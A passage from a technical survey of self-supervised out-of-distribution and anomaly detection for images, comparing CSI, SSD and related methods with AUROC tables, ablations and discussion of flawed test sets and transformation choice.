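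CSI's lead is too large to dismiss this way. On CIFAR-10 it ranked a normal image more anomalous than a real anomaly in 5.7% of pairs, half the rate of rotation alone on the same network. On ImageNet-30 it averaged 91.6%, against 85.7% for the best detector of Hendrycks and colleagues, which added self-attention.

The gains on CIFAR-100 were largest where Golan and El-Yaniv's 72-transformation classifier had been weakest. AUROC rose from 58.0% to 81.5% for invertebrates other than insects, from 59.1% to 81.9% for household electrical devices and from 65.0% to 83.9% for insects. Rotation alone on the ResNet-18 reached only 60.7% for the invertebrates, so a better network does not explain the gains. They probably come from the contrastive part of CSI, which trains the network to tell each image from all the others. This works even for objects with no fixed upright position, such as crabs and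 telephones.

The average still hides some weak spots. Tack and colleagues published the AUROC for every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and these are some of the closest pairs:

| Normal class | Anomaly | AUROC | AUROC with the two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | Dogs | 67.0% | 90.3% |
| Deer | Horses | 69.0% | 94.2% |
| Trucks | Cars | 72.3% | 95.0% |
| Planes | Cars | 74.1% | 99.3% |

A detector trained on cars easily rejects trucks, but one trained on trucks accepts many cars. Golan and El-Yaniv found a similar asymmetry between the digits 3 and 8. Whether an anomaly is "near" therefore depends on which class the detector learned from, as well as on how alike the two classes look.

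### Several classes, with and without labels

CSI needs no changes to train on several classes without labels. For labelled data, Tack and colleagues used supervised contrastive learning and made the rotation part of the label, so "upright truck" and "upside-down truck" are separate classes and CIFAR-10's 10 classes become 40. They dropped the separate rotation loss because these labels already include the rotation. At test time, the classifier averages its class logits over the four rotated copies, and the detection score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

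The table gives AUROCs for training on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The blends are averages of two CIFAR-10 test images.

| OOD images | Rotation only, no labels | CSI, no labels | Ordinary classifier, labels | CSI, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.6% | 99.8% | 88.6% | 97.9% |
| LSUN, fixed | 77.7% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| ImageNet, fixed | 83.2% | 93.3% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 92.2% |
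| Blends | 64.0% | 79.3% | 75.4% | 80.1% |

Without any labels, CSI beat the ordinary labelled classifier on all five sets. It also avoids a well-known failure of generative models, which estimate how probable an image is. Two such models trained on CIFAR-10 usually assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, for an AUROC of 8.3%.

With unlabelled ImageNet-30 as the training data, rotation prediction alone was nearly useless for detecting scenes from Places365, scoring 52.6%, while CSI scored 78.3%. On photographs of dog breeds, rotation prediction scored 77.2% and CSI scored 97.1%.

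CSI's advantage over rotation prediction is less clear when labels are available, and its large lead on CIFAR-10 occurs only without them. *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa, 2021) compared CSI with the labelled method of Hendrycks and colleagues, using a ResNet-18 and the same training budget for both. Averaged over six OOD sets, the AUROCs were 94.4% for CSI and 94.1% for the older method when trained on CIFAR-10, 80.0% and 77.5% on CIFAR-100, and 95.7% and 91.4% on ImageNet-30. On the near-OOD test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, they were nearly equal, at 92.1% and 91.9%.

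### Which part of CSI does the work

Tack and colleagues removed parts of the loss and scored each version with the matching part of the score. These are mean AUROCs on one-class CIFAR-10:

| Training loss | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 87.9% |
| Rotation classifier only | 88.6% |
| Contrastive loss with rotated copies as different images | 91.6% |
| Both (CSI) | 94.3% |

SimCLR and the rotation classifier are about equally good on their own, and each improves when combined with the other.

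Another experiment kept the fully trained CSI network and changed only the score. The rotation classifier's logits alone gave 93.8%, compared with 93.3% for the contrastive terms (similarity and norm) and 94.3% for the full score. The same kind of rotation score reaches only 88.6% when the network is trained to predict rotations without the contrastive task. More than nine-tenths of CSI's gain over rotation prediction therefore comes from better features, and adding the contrastive terms to the score contributes only half a point. A user short of memory could drop those terms and would then not need to store any training images.

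Adding rotation to SimCLR in the usual way, which treats rotated copies as the same image, lowers AUROC from 87.9% to 76.5%. The full CSI method, which uses rotation as the shifting transformation and so treats rotated copies as different images, raises it to 94.3%.

Features that are good for detecting anomalies are not necessarily better for classifying objects. Tack and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features learned from unlabelled CIFAR-10, and its accuracy was 90.5% with SimCLR and 90.2% with CSI. Miyai and colleagues found that treating rotated copies as different images lowered SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by one point but raised it on Tiny ImageNet by about as much. Predicting the rotation seems to help, however. In *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021) added a rotation classifier to SimCLR and got better features for classification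 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also found that, as with rotation, features got worse when the network learned to ignore vertical flips, blurring or colour inversion, and better when it learned to predict them. For mirroring and the removal of colour, ignoring the change gave better features.

### Choosing a shifting transformation

Golan and El-Yaniv had chosen their transformations partly by trial and error. Tack and colleagues instead propose a test that needs only normal images. They train an ordinary SimCLR network, apply a candidate transformation to normal images, and compute the AUROC of $s_{\text{con}}$ for separating the transformed images from the originals. They call this value the transformation's "OOD-ness". A value near 50% means that $s_{\text{con}}$ barely separates the two sets, so the transformed images would make poor pseudo-anomalies.

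CSI tests six candidate transformations on one-class CIFAR-10, where SimCLR alone scores 87.9%. Among them, Cutout masks part of the image, the Sobel filter keeps only the edges, and permutation cuts the image into equal pieces and shuffles them.

| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUROC, copies count as the same image | AUROC, copies count as different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel filter | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
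| Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Cutout | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Permutation | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |

The two transformations with the highest OOD-ness also give the best detectors, but OOD-ness is otherwise a rough guide to detector performance. Cutout ranks third in OOD-ness but fifth in the last column, and rotation beats the permutation by 3.6 points although their OOD-ness is nearly equal. Combining rotation with noise, blur or the permutation raised AUROC by less than half a point.

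Random cropping matters more than rotation in CSI. When Tack and colleagues removed cropping from SimCLR, AUROC dropped from 87.9% to 55.7%, barely above chance. The contrastive task depends on cropping because two copies of a photograph are too easy to match when they show the same pixels in the same places.

Tack and colleagues tried using real outliers as the different images, as outlier exposure does, but this made detection worse. They think this is because the contrastive loss also pushes the outliers away from one another, which trains the model to make distinctions that the detector doesn't need.

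A NeurIPS reviewer accepted that rotation might work on curated sets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but doubted that it would suffice for real data. The paper contains an experiment that partly supports this doubt. Tack and colleagues trained on Textures, whose images mostly have no right way up, and used photographs of textiles as anomalies. Rotation had an OOD-ness of 50.6%, which is chance, and noise had 75.7%. The resulting AUROCs were:

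- 70.3% for SimCLR with no shifting transformation
- 65.9% for CSI with rotation
- 80.1% for CSI with Gaussian noise

Rotation hurts here because the loss penalises the network for giving similar features to images that look alike. Tack and colleagues point out that steel surfaces, fabrics and aerial photographs, which are common subjects in industrial inspection and mapping, have the same property. The OOD-ness test would have indicated in advance that rotation was unsuitable, which is better than finding out by trial and error. But the test measures only how a transformation affects normal images, so a transformation can pass without resembling the anomalies that appear later.

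Even within one dataset, some images have no clear orientation. Miyai and colleagues used a rotation classifier's uncertainty to find these images, and identified 12% of CIFAR-100 and 31% of Tiny ImageNet. They then trained SimCLR to treat rotated copies of these images as the same image and rotated copies of the rest as different images, which raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 62.7% to 63.4%. They tested only classification, so it is unknown whether sorting images this way would also help anomaly detection.

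### Two test sets with resizing artefacts

Many papers had tested CIFAR-10 detectors on shrunken versions of LSUN and ImageNet released by Liang and colleagues, who proposed ODIN. Tack and colleagues discovered that faulty resizing had left visible noise in these images. A detector could find the noise without recognising anything in the picture.

To demonstrate this, they built a detector with no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity called total variation (TV), and compares the result with the average for the training images:

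$$s_{\text{smooth}}(x)=\Big|\,\text{TV}(x)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{TV}(x_m)\Big|$$

A large value means the image is unusually rough or smooth. The detector's AUROC was 95.7% on the resized LSUN and 90.5% on the resized ImageNet. On LSUN it beat rotation prediction, which scored 89.2% without labels.

Tack and colleagues then made new versions with a standard resizing function. The "fixed" LSUN has 1,000 images from each of ten scene types. The "fixed" ImageNet has 10,000 images from ImageNet-30, leaving out four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as airliners and ambulances. On these sets the smoothness detector scored 44.1% and 52.8%, close to guessing. On LSUN, CSI fell from 97.5% to 90.3% and rotation prediction fell from 89.2% to 77.7%.

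High scores on the old sets are therefore weak evidence that a method can recognise unfamiliar objects. Those sets appear in a large share of the results from before 2020, including the ODIN figures quoted earlier. The house numbers in SVHN have a similar weakness, which resizing can't fix, and the smoothness detector reached 85.9% on them. It scored 52.1% on CIFAR-100, which is a good reason to trust that test more.

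### What CSI costs

CSI takes a lot of computation to train and to run. Tack and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes over the data, and each pass uses eight copies of every photograph, two at each of four angles. Scoring uses 40 randomly altered copies of each test image and compares their features with those of the training images. *Novelty Detection via Contrastive Learning with Negative Data Augmentation* (2021), which proposes a rival detector, criticises the score as complex and demanding in computation and memory.

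The memory problem is easy to solve by clustering the training features and storing only the cluster centres. Tack and colleagues kept 1% as many centres as there were training images. On one-class CIFAR-10 that means 50 centres for each rotation instead of 5,000 feature vectors, and AUROC fell by only 0.1 points. Reducing the 40 samples to four lowers AUROC by about two points to 92.2%, still well above rotation prediction. Neither change shortens the long training.

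### Automatic transformations and better score combining

Mohseni and colleagues tried to avoid choosing the transformation by hand. Their system searches for the best subset of seven candidates, which include rotation, shifts, blurring, sharpening and colour changes. It learns a weight for each transformation in the subset and trains the network to predict all of them, without a contrastive loss. Rotation was the most effective single transformation for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 but among the least effective for CIFAR-100, where sharpening and colour changes worked better.

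| Setting | CSI | Automatic selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-class CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| Unlabelled CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 89.8% |
| Unlabelled CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 84.0% |
| Unlabelled ImageNet-30 | 92.1% | 96.6% |

Choosing transformations to suit the data evidently matters a good deal, and on CIFAR-100 it matters more than the contrastive loss. However, the unlabelled comparisons may not be quite even, because Mohseni and colleagues describe their search as minimising the error of the class predictions on validation images, which requires labels. *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2024) also aims to suit the transformations to the data, but within contrastive learning. It generates the "different" images automatically instead of fixing one transformation in advance.

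Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, left CSI's training alone and changed how it combines its 12 sub-scores, which are the similarity, norm and logit at each of four angles. They first convert each sub-score to a z-value, which expresses its rank among the training images on the scale of a standard normal distribution. A z-value of −2, for example, means that about 98% of training images scored higher. Their combined score, derived from a likelihood-ratio test, is

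$$t=\sum_{l=1}^{12}\begin{cases}-\tfrac12 z_l^2 & \text{if } z_l\le-\varepsilon\\[2pt] \varepsilon z_l+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with ε at 0.25. Low z-values count by their square, so one very unusual sub-score outweighs several slightly unusual ones. Suppose one image has a single z-value of −4 and another has four of −1, with all the others at zero. Simply adding the z-values gives −4 for both images, but t is −7.7 for the first and −1.8 for the second.

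The benefit depended on the training data. With SVHN as the training set, the average AUROC over four OOD sets rose from 96.0% to 97.1%, and the share of OOD images detected at a realistic false-alarm rate of 5% rose from 75.0% to 84.7%. With CIFAR-10, the detection rate rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100 images it stayed at 45%, so the detector missed more than half of these near-OOD images despite an AUROC of about 87%. Reehorst and Schniter trained for only 100 passes through the data, so a fully trained CSI might do better.

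Another NeurIPS reviewer had asked how to set that threshold in practice. Reehorst and Schniter offer a method that needs no anomalies. They score a held-out set of normal images and choose a threshold that flags slightly fewer of them than the desired false-alarm rate allows. This margin accounts for chance variation in the sample, so that the true rate stays below the target with, say, 90% probability. The guarantee covers false alarms on images like the held-out ones, but not the share of anomalies the detector will catch.

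## SSD: contrastive features with a Mahalanobis distance

Rotation prediction and CSI both require someone to know how to alter an image so that it looks wrong. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) avoids this requirement by training a network on unlabelled images with SimCLR's contrastive loss and no rotation task, then scoring a test image by how far its features lie from those of the training images. The paper also compares contrastive loss with rotation loss directly.

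### The score

After training, SSD drops the small extra network that SimCLR uses for its loss and keeps the encoder f. It divides each feature vector by its length, giving $z=f(x)/\lVert f(x)\rVert$, and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these vectors over the training set. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$s(x)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of this matrix to divide the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction.

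Suppose there are only two features, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.02 over the training images. A new familiar image deviates from the mean by 0.3 in the first feature and 0.01 in the second. An OOD image deviates by 0.05 and 0.1. By ordinary distance the familiar image is further from the mean, at 0.30 against 0.11, so the detector would rank the two wrongly. Dividing each squared deviation by the feature's variance and adding the results gives 0.09/0.04 + 0.0001/0.0004 = 2.5 for the familiar image and 0.0025/0.04 + 0.01/0.0004 = 25.1 for the OOD image. The OOD image now scores higher because its deviation of 0.1 in the second feature is five standard deviations.

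Mai and colleagues had a similar problem with tabular data, where directions with a lot of irrelevant variation hid the anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance gives those directions less weight.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) had already applied the Mahalanobis distance to the features of classifiers trained with labels. SSD has no labels, so it treats the whole training set as one cluster. Sehwag and colleagues also tried using more clusters. Features from the network's last block worked best, and with those features AUROC fell as the number of clusters grew.

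Dividing each feature vector by its length discards the norm, which Tack and colleagues found to be the better of CSI's two contrastive signals. For a Mahalanobis distance, however, differences in the norm seem to be harmful. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein report that Mahalanobis detectors perform very unevenly across networks trained on ImageNet. They link this to large differences in feature length, which violate the assumption that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, and report that dividing by the length mitigates the problem.

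### Contrastive loss against rotation loss

Sehwag and colleagues compared the two losses in the unlabelled multi-class setting, using a ResNet-50 for SSD. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training data | OOD images | Rotation loss | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 50.1% | 69.6% |
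| Mean | | 80.9% | 88.7% |

The reported 9.6% gain in SSD's average is relative. The absolute difference is 7.8 percentage points, which is 9.6% of 80.9. The rotation baseline looks fair, because Tack and colleagues got similar results with a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10.

Over 90% of the total gain comes from the two pairs that combine CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. House numbers are easy for both losses. When CIFAR-100 is the training data and CIFAR-10 is OOD, rotation loss does no better than chance. Most objects in both datasets have the same upright orientation. CIFAR-100 also includes round objects such as oranges, so some in-distribution images get a high loss.

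SSD does better on this pair but is still a poor detector. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, SSD also accepts 89.4% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Detection performance seems to depend mainly on good contrastive features. When Sehwag and colleagues lowered the temperature in the contrastive loss from 0.5 to 0.001, classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.5% to 70.8%, and the AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell from 89.5% to 66.7%. The number of training passes and the batch size also had a large effect on this pair of datasets, but network size had little.

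On STL-10, adding 10,000 unlabelled images to the original 5,000 also raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100, from 94.7% to 99.4%. A score of 99.4% is suspiciously high for datasets with such similar objects. STL-10 images are 96 pixels wide and CIFAR-100 images only 32, so the CIFAR-100 images had to be enlarged, and the detector may partly be responding to blur.

### Features learned without labels and with them

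Sehwag and colleagues then asked whether labels are needed at all. They trained the same network as an ordinary classifier, with the same training budget, and applied the Mahalanobis distance to its features. Their main table covers 23 pairs of datasets. SSD is ahead on 15, level on three and behind on five. A selection:

| Training data | OOD images | SSD | Supervised features |
|---|---|---|---|
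| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 95.2% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 79.6% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 82.9% | 98.8% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.8% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 45.2% | 75.5% |

This is a good result for unlabelled training, but it is weaker evidence about labelled classifiers than it appears, because the Mahalanobis distance is sometimes a bad choice for supervised features. In Sehwag and colleagues' own comparison, with CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD images, the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier reaches 78.0%, well above SSD's 69.6%. So labels did help on the hardest CIFAR pair, even with the simplest score.

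ImageNet-O is a set of images from outside ImageNet's thousand classes, chosen because an ordinary ImageNet classifier is confident about them. The printed scores on it are 45.2% for SSD, which is below chance, and 75.5% for the supervised features, but the two columns may be swapped. For textures, the main table gives SSD 95.4% and the supervised features 85.1%, while the appendix gives 85.4% and 95.4%. The appendix also reverses the figures for house numbers and blobs, but it leaves out ImageNet-O, so the correct order there is uncertain. A score below chance means the detector tended to rank these images as more familiar than ImageNet's own, which would be less surprising for the supervised network, since the images were selected to fool one like it. A list of reminders left at the end of the paper's online version includes one to double-check ImageNet-O.

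A stronger argument for SSD is that it doesn't depend on how finely the data is labeled, because it uses no labels. When Sehwag and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five groups, and then into two, the supervised detectors got much worse, while SSD was unaffected.

### SSDk: a few known outliers

Sometimes a user already has a few examples of what the detector should catch. SSDk uses them by fitting a second mean and covariance to the known outliers and subtracting the distance to them:

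$$s(x)=(z-\mu_{\text{in}})^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{in}}^{-1}(z-\mu_{\text{in}})-(z-\mu_{\text{out}})^{\top}S_{\text{out}}^{-1}(z-\mu_{\text{out}})$$

The score is high for an image that is far from the training data and close to the known outliers. Here k is the number of examples from each class of the OOD dataset, so k = 5 means 50 images when that dataset is CIFAR-10.

Fifty images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for features with 2,048 dimensions, and the usual estimate would have no inverse. Sehwag and colleagues therefore make ten altered copies of each outlier and use a shrinkage estimator, which blends the usual estimate with a simpler, invertible matrix. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, shrinkage alone raised the AUROC from 69.6% to 77.1%, and adding the altered copies raised it to 78.3%. With 1,000 known outliers, the AUROC reached 89.4%.

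Known outliers did not always help. With STL-10 as the training data, using five known outliers per class lowered the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 94.8% to 90.0%. The comparison with other detectors is also uneven, because SSDk's known outliers come from the same dataset as the test outliers. Outlier exposure avoids this overlap. SSDk is better suited to cases where the same kind of anomaly recurs.

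### SSD+ and the contrastive loss beside class labels

SSD+ uses class labels during training. Hendrycks and colleagues had added a self-supervised loss to the classification loss, which requires choosing a weight for it. Sehwag and colleagues instead used supervised contrastive learning, as CSI does with labels, so all images of the same class count as partners. If $u_i$ is the output of the extra network for copy i and $N_{y_i}$ is the number of photographs in the batch with the same label, the loss for that copy is

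$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\frac{1}{2N_{y_i}-1}\sum_{k\neq i,\;y_k=y_i}\exp(\text{sim}(u_i,u_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(u_i,u_k)/\tau)}$$

If every photograph in the batch has its own label, this is SimCLR's loss again.

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had kept the two losses separate. Like Moon and colleagues, they argue that a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its classes apart. Their example uses points in a plane. Two classes differ only in the horizontal coordinate, and the OOD points differ from both in the vertical coordinate. A network trained only on the labels doesn't need to represent the vertical coordinate, and it detects the OOD points with an AUROC of 0.67. With contrastive training, which requires the network to distinguish every point from every other, the AUROC is 1.00.

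Their system trains with the contrastive loss alone for a long time, and then more briefly with the contrastive and classification losses together. It fits one Gaussian distribution to the features of each class c and scores an image by the best match, so a high score means a familiar image:

$$s(x)=\max_c\Big[-(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)-\log\big((2\pi)^n\det\Sigma_c\big)\Big]$$

Here n is the number of features. The second term corrects for the size of each cluster, because too many inputs would otherwise count as members of a spread-out cluster.

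Sehwag and colleagues list both systems beside earlier labelled detectors. Winkens and colleagues used a network four times as wide.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8% | 95.9% | 78.0% | 78.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.3% | 98.4% | 75.7% | 86.9% |
| Winkens and colleagues | 92.9% | 99.5% | 78.3% | 95.6% |
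| SSD+ | 93.4% | 99.9% | 78.3% | 98.2% |

SSD+ has the best average, 92.4% compared with 91.6% for Winkens and colleagues. But for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues got their 78.3% by training a small classifier on the features and using its softmax probabilities. The Mahalanobis distance gives only 71% or 72% on that pair, and neither system improves much on MSP there. With the Mahalanobis distance throughout, the SSD+ average would be about 91%, slightly below the older system's.

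On CIFAR-10, using labels reduced the share of CIFAR-100 images that SSD missed while accepting 95% of familiar images from 50.7% to 38.5%. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled images, labels made SSD slightly worse on three of four OOD sets. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) found that labels usually helped detectors that scored contrastive features by their nearest neighbours. For text classifiers, *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) found that the Mahalanobis distance was the best score on average, but that supervised contrastive training did not generally improve detection.

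The ablation by Winkens and colleagues shows how much of their result is due to contrastive learning. It also varies label smoothing, which trains a classifier to give the correct class a probability slightly below 100%. The smoothing makes the features of each class cluster more tightly, so a Gaussian fits them better.

| Training | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
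|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.9% | 81.1% | 96.7% |
| With label smoothing | 74.1% | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| With contrastive loss | 72.1% | 90.9% | 98.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 92.9% | 99.5% |

Label smoothing helps about as much as contrastive training does and requires almost no extra computation. When added to label smoothing, the contrastive loss still improves results by 4.2, 2.1 and 0.3 points, with the largest gain on the hardest pair.

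Winkens and colleagues also proposed a measure of how near an OOD class is to the familiar classes. They train five classifiers on the familiar and OOD classes together, then take the logarithm of the average probability they give to the familiar classes when shown an OOD image. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this "confusion log probability" is −1.93 for leopards (a probability of about 15%) and −5.34 for oak trees (about 0.5%). Contrastive training helped most on the images that were nearest by this measure. Ten of the twelve worst remaining mistakes they show are images of pickup trucks, buses or a streetcar, which the network took for CIFAR-10's cars and trucks. Some of these mistakes are faults in the test, since a pickup truck is arguably a truck.

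### One class, and the value of rotated copies

On one-class CIFAR-10, SSD averages 90.0% and CSI 94.3%. CSI leads on all ten classes, by between 0.6 points (cars) and 9.1 points (deer), even though SSD used a larger network. SSD is about level with the three-headed rotation-and-shift detector of Hendrycks and colleagues. But CSI has no such lead with several unlabelled classes; on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, SSD scores 90.6% and CSI 89.2%.

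The 4.3-point gap doesn't isolate the contribution of rotated copies, because CSI also trains a rotation classifier and averages its score over many altered copies of the test image. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) provide a better comparison in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*. They first learn features with a self-supervised task, then discard the task's own output and fit a simple one-class detector, either kernel density estimation (KDE) or a one-class SVM, to the features of the normal images. Separating the two stages let them change the task and the detector one at a time on the same ResNet-18.

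The table gives their mean AUROCs. The CelebA test uses photographs of faces, with faces wearing glasses as the anomalies.

| Features | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 superclasses | Cats vs dogs | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Rotation classifier | 86.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% | 51.4% |
| Rotation | KDE | 89.3% | 81.9% | 86.4% | 77.4% |
| Rotation, extra network in training | KDE | 91.3% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 69.5% |
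| Contrastive | KDE | 89.0% | 82.4% | 87.7% | 84.6% |
| Contrastive, rotated copies as different images | KDE | 92.4% | 86.5% | 89.6% | 85.6% |

Rotated copies add 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 with everything else fixed. Tack and colleagues, who developed CSI, found a 3.7-point gain from the same change, so the benefit of rotated copies on this test is fairly well established. Most of the rest of CSI's advantage comes from its rotation classifier.

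The table also shows that the early rotation detectors made poor use of their features. Replacing the rotation classifier's probabilities with KDE, with no further training, improved all four results. The improvement was largest on CelebA, where the rotation classifier had performed close to chance because glasses don't change which way up a face is. On MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial products with and without defects, the change raised the AUROC from 71.0% to 83.5%.

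Rotation prediction beats plain contrastive learning on one-class CIFAR-10 when KDE is the score and an extra network sits between the features and the rotation output during training. Sehwag and colleagues found the opposite with several classes. Both results can hold if contrastive learning has a particular weakness when all the training images belong to one class.

Sohn and colleagues think the contrastive loss conflicts with one-class detection. The loss pushes apart any two different photographs, even two photographs of horses, while a one-class detector needs all the horses close together. With enough images in the batch, the loss is lowest when the features spread evenly over a sphere, and then every anomaly has some normal image nearby. In their experiments, larger batches produced more evenly spread outputs. Their best batch size for one class was only 32, whereas contrastive learning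 on several classes usually benefits from large batches.

Sehwag and colleagues addressed the same problem in their one-class experiments by adding a small penalty that pulls features towards the batch average. They also lowered the temperature to 0.1 to weaken the separation between images, although this had worsened detection on the full CIFAR-10.

In *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)*, Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) trained SimCLR on single CIFAR-10 classes for much longer than usual. Detection peaked within a few hundred passes through the data and then got much worse as the features spread out, although a simple classifier could still identify objects from them almost as accurately as before. SimSiam, a related method that pulls matching copies together but pushes nothing apart, kept nearly the same detection performance after its peak.

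Tack and colleagues treat rotated copies as stand-ins for anomalies. Sohn and colleagues argue instead that the copies help by taking up part of the sphere, which leaves the upright images in a more compact region. To support this, they treated mirrored copies, instead of rotated ones, as different from the originals. A mirrored horse is a poor stand-in for an anomaly, yet the AUROC on CIFAR-10 still rose to 90.7%. Combining mirrored and rotated copies gave 93.7%.

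There may be other ways to achieve compactness. Yousef and colleagues rescale the features to unit length inside the network during training, before the extra network that computes the loss. This kept SimCLR's detection from collapsing over thousands of training passes. Their method uses no rotated copies, so it doesn't assume that normal images have a right way up, and they report results comparable to those of more complex methods.

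## A test across 420 tasks: does the transformation match the anomaly?

Yousef and colleagues also object that using rotated copies as stand-ins for anomalies assumes that real anomalies resemble rotated images. *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2023) tested this kind of assumption on 420 detection tasks, with rotation and 12 other transformations.

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the size of the network. For an ordinary classifier, researchers try several values and keep the one that does best on labelled validation images. For an anomaly detector, they have no labelled anomalies to validate on. If they compare transformations by test score and report the best one, they are using information that nobody would have in practice, and the reported score is too high. Yoo and colleagues call this cherry-picking and argue that it has made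 self-supervised detection look more successful than it is. They make a similar complaint about outlier exposure, where researchers used different collections of outliers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Three detectors and two kinds of task

The study covers three detectors. Two of them also have a version without any transformation, which serves as a baseline for measuring how much a transformation helps or hurts detection.

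- A **denoising autoencoder** receives a transformed image and learns to rebuild the original. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error. Without the transformation it is an ordinary autoencoder.
- **DeepSAD** pulls the features of normal images towards a centre, as Deep SVDD does, and also pushes the features of transformed copies away from it. Without the transformed copies it is Deep SVDD.
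- The **transformation predictor** is Golan and El-Yaniv's method with the simpler of their two scores. It has nothing to predict without a transformation, so it has no such baseline.

In 60 of the tasks, Yoo and colleagues made the anomalies themselves. For each task, they took one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 or SVHN as normal and altered some of its test images in one of three ways: blanking out a patch (CutOut), flipping the image upside down or inverting its colours. The other 360 tasks use real images of another class as the anomalies, with one task for each ordered pair of classes within MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

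### What a mismatch costs

In the paper's main example, the anomalies are flipped images. A detector trained with flips reaches an AUROC of 98%, and one trained with CutOut reaches 67%. The table gives averages on CIFAR-10 for two of the detectors. "Geometric set" means rotations, flips and shifts combined.

| Detector | Trained with | Missing patch | Flipped | Inverted colours | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
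| Denoising autoencoder | CutOut | 97.4% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| | Flip | 77.1% | 86.5% | 77.2% | 69.1% |
| | Inversion | 74.6% | 66.3% | 97.0% | 69.0% |
| | Geometric set | 81.3% | 72.6% | 72.4% | 62.1% |
| Transformation predictor | CutOut | 79.7% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| | Flip | 63.9% | 95.9% | 83.6% | 78.0% |
| | Inversion | 64.5% | 71.7% | 99.4% | 75.3% |
| | Geometric set | 76.0% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 86.3% |

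For each kind of synthetic anomaly, the matching transformation did best, and the same was true of DeepSAD. This is hardly surprising, since the detector was trained on the same alteration it has to find. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that the finding may look obvious.

When the anomalies had a missing patch, the autoencoder performed significantly worse with nine of the 13 transformations, including rotation, than when trained without one. The only three that helped were CutOut and two versions of CutPaste, which moves a patch of the image elsewhere. When the anomalies were flipped or had inverted colours, none of the 13 made the autoencoder significantly worse, but five significantly reduced DeepSAD's ability to detect flipped images.

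Detection also depends on the strength of the transformation. The patches missing from the anomalies were about a fifth of the image's width on average. Training the autoencoder with patches up to two-fifths of the width improved detection, but patches of three-fifths or more made it worse than the baseline.

A good match helps because the autoencoder learns to undo the transformation, so it also "repairs" any anomaly that looks like a transformed normal image. Yoo and colleagues trained an autoencoder with rotation on house-number images of the digit 6, then tested it on 9s. It turned many of the 9s into 6s, which differ a lot from the input, so the 9s got high anomaly scores. AUROC was 90.3%, compared with 54.9% for the ordinary autoencoder.

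### The transformation predictor

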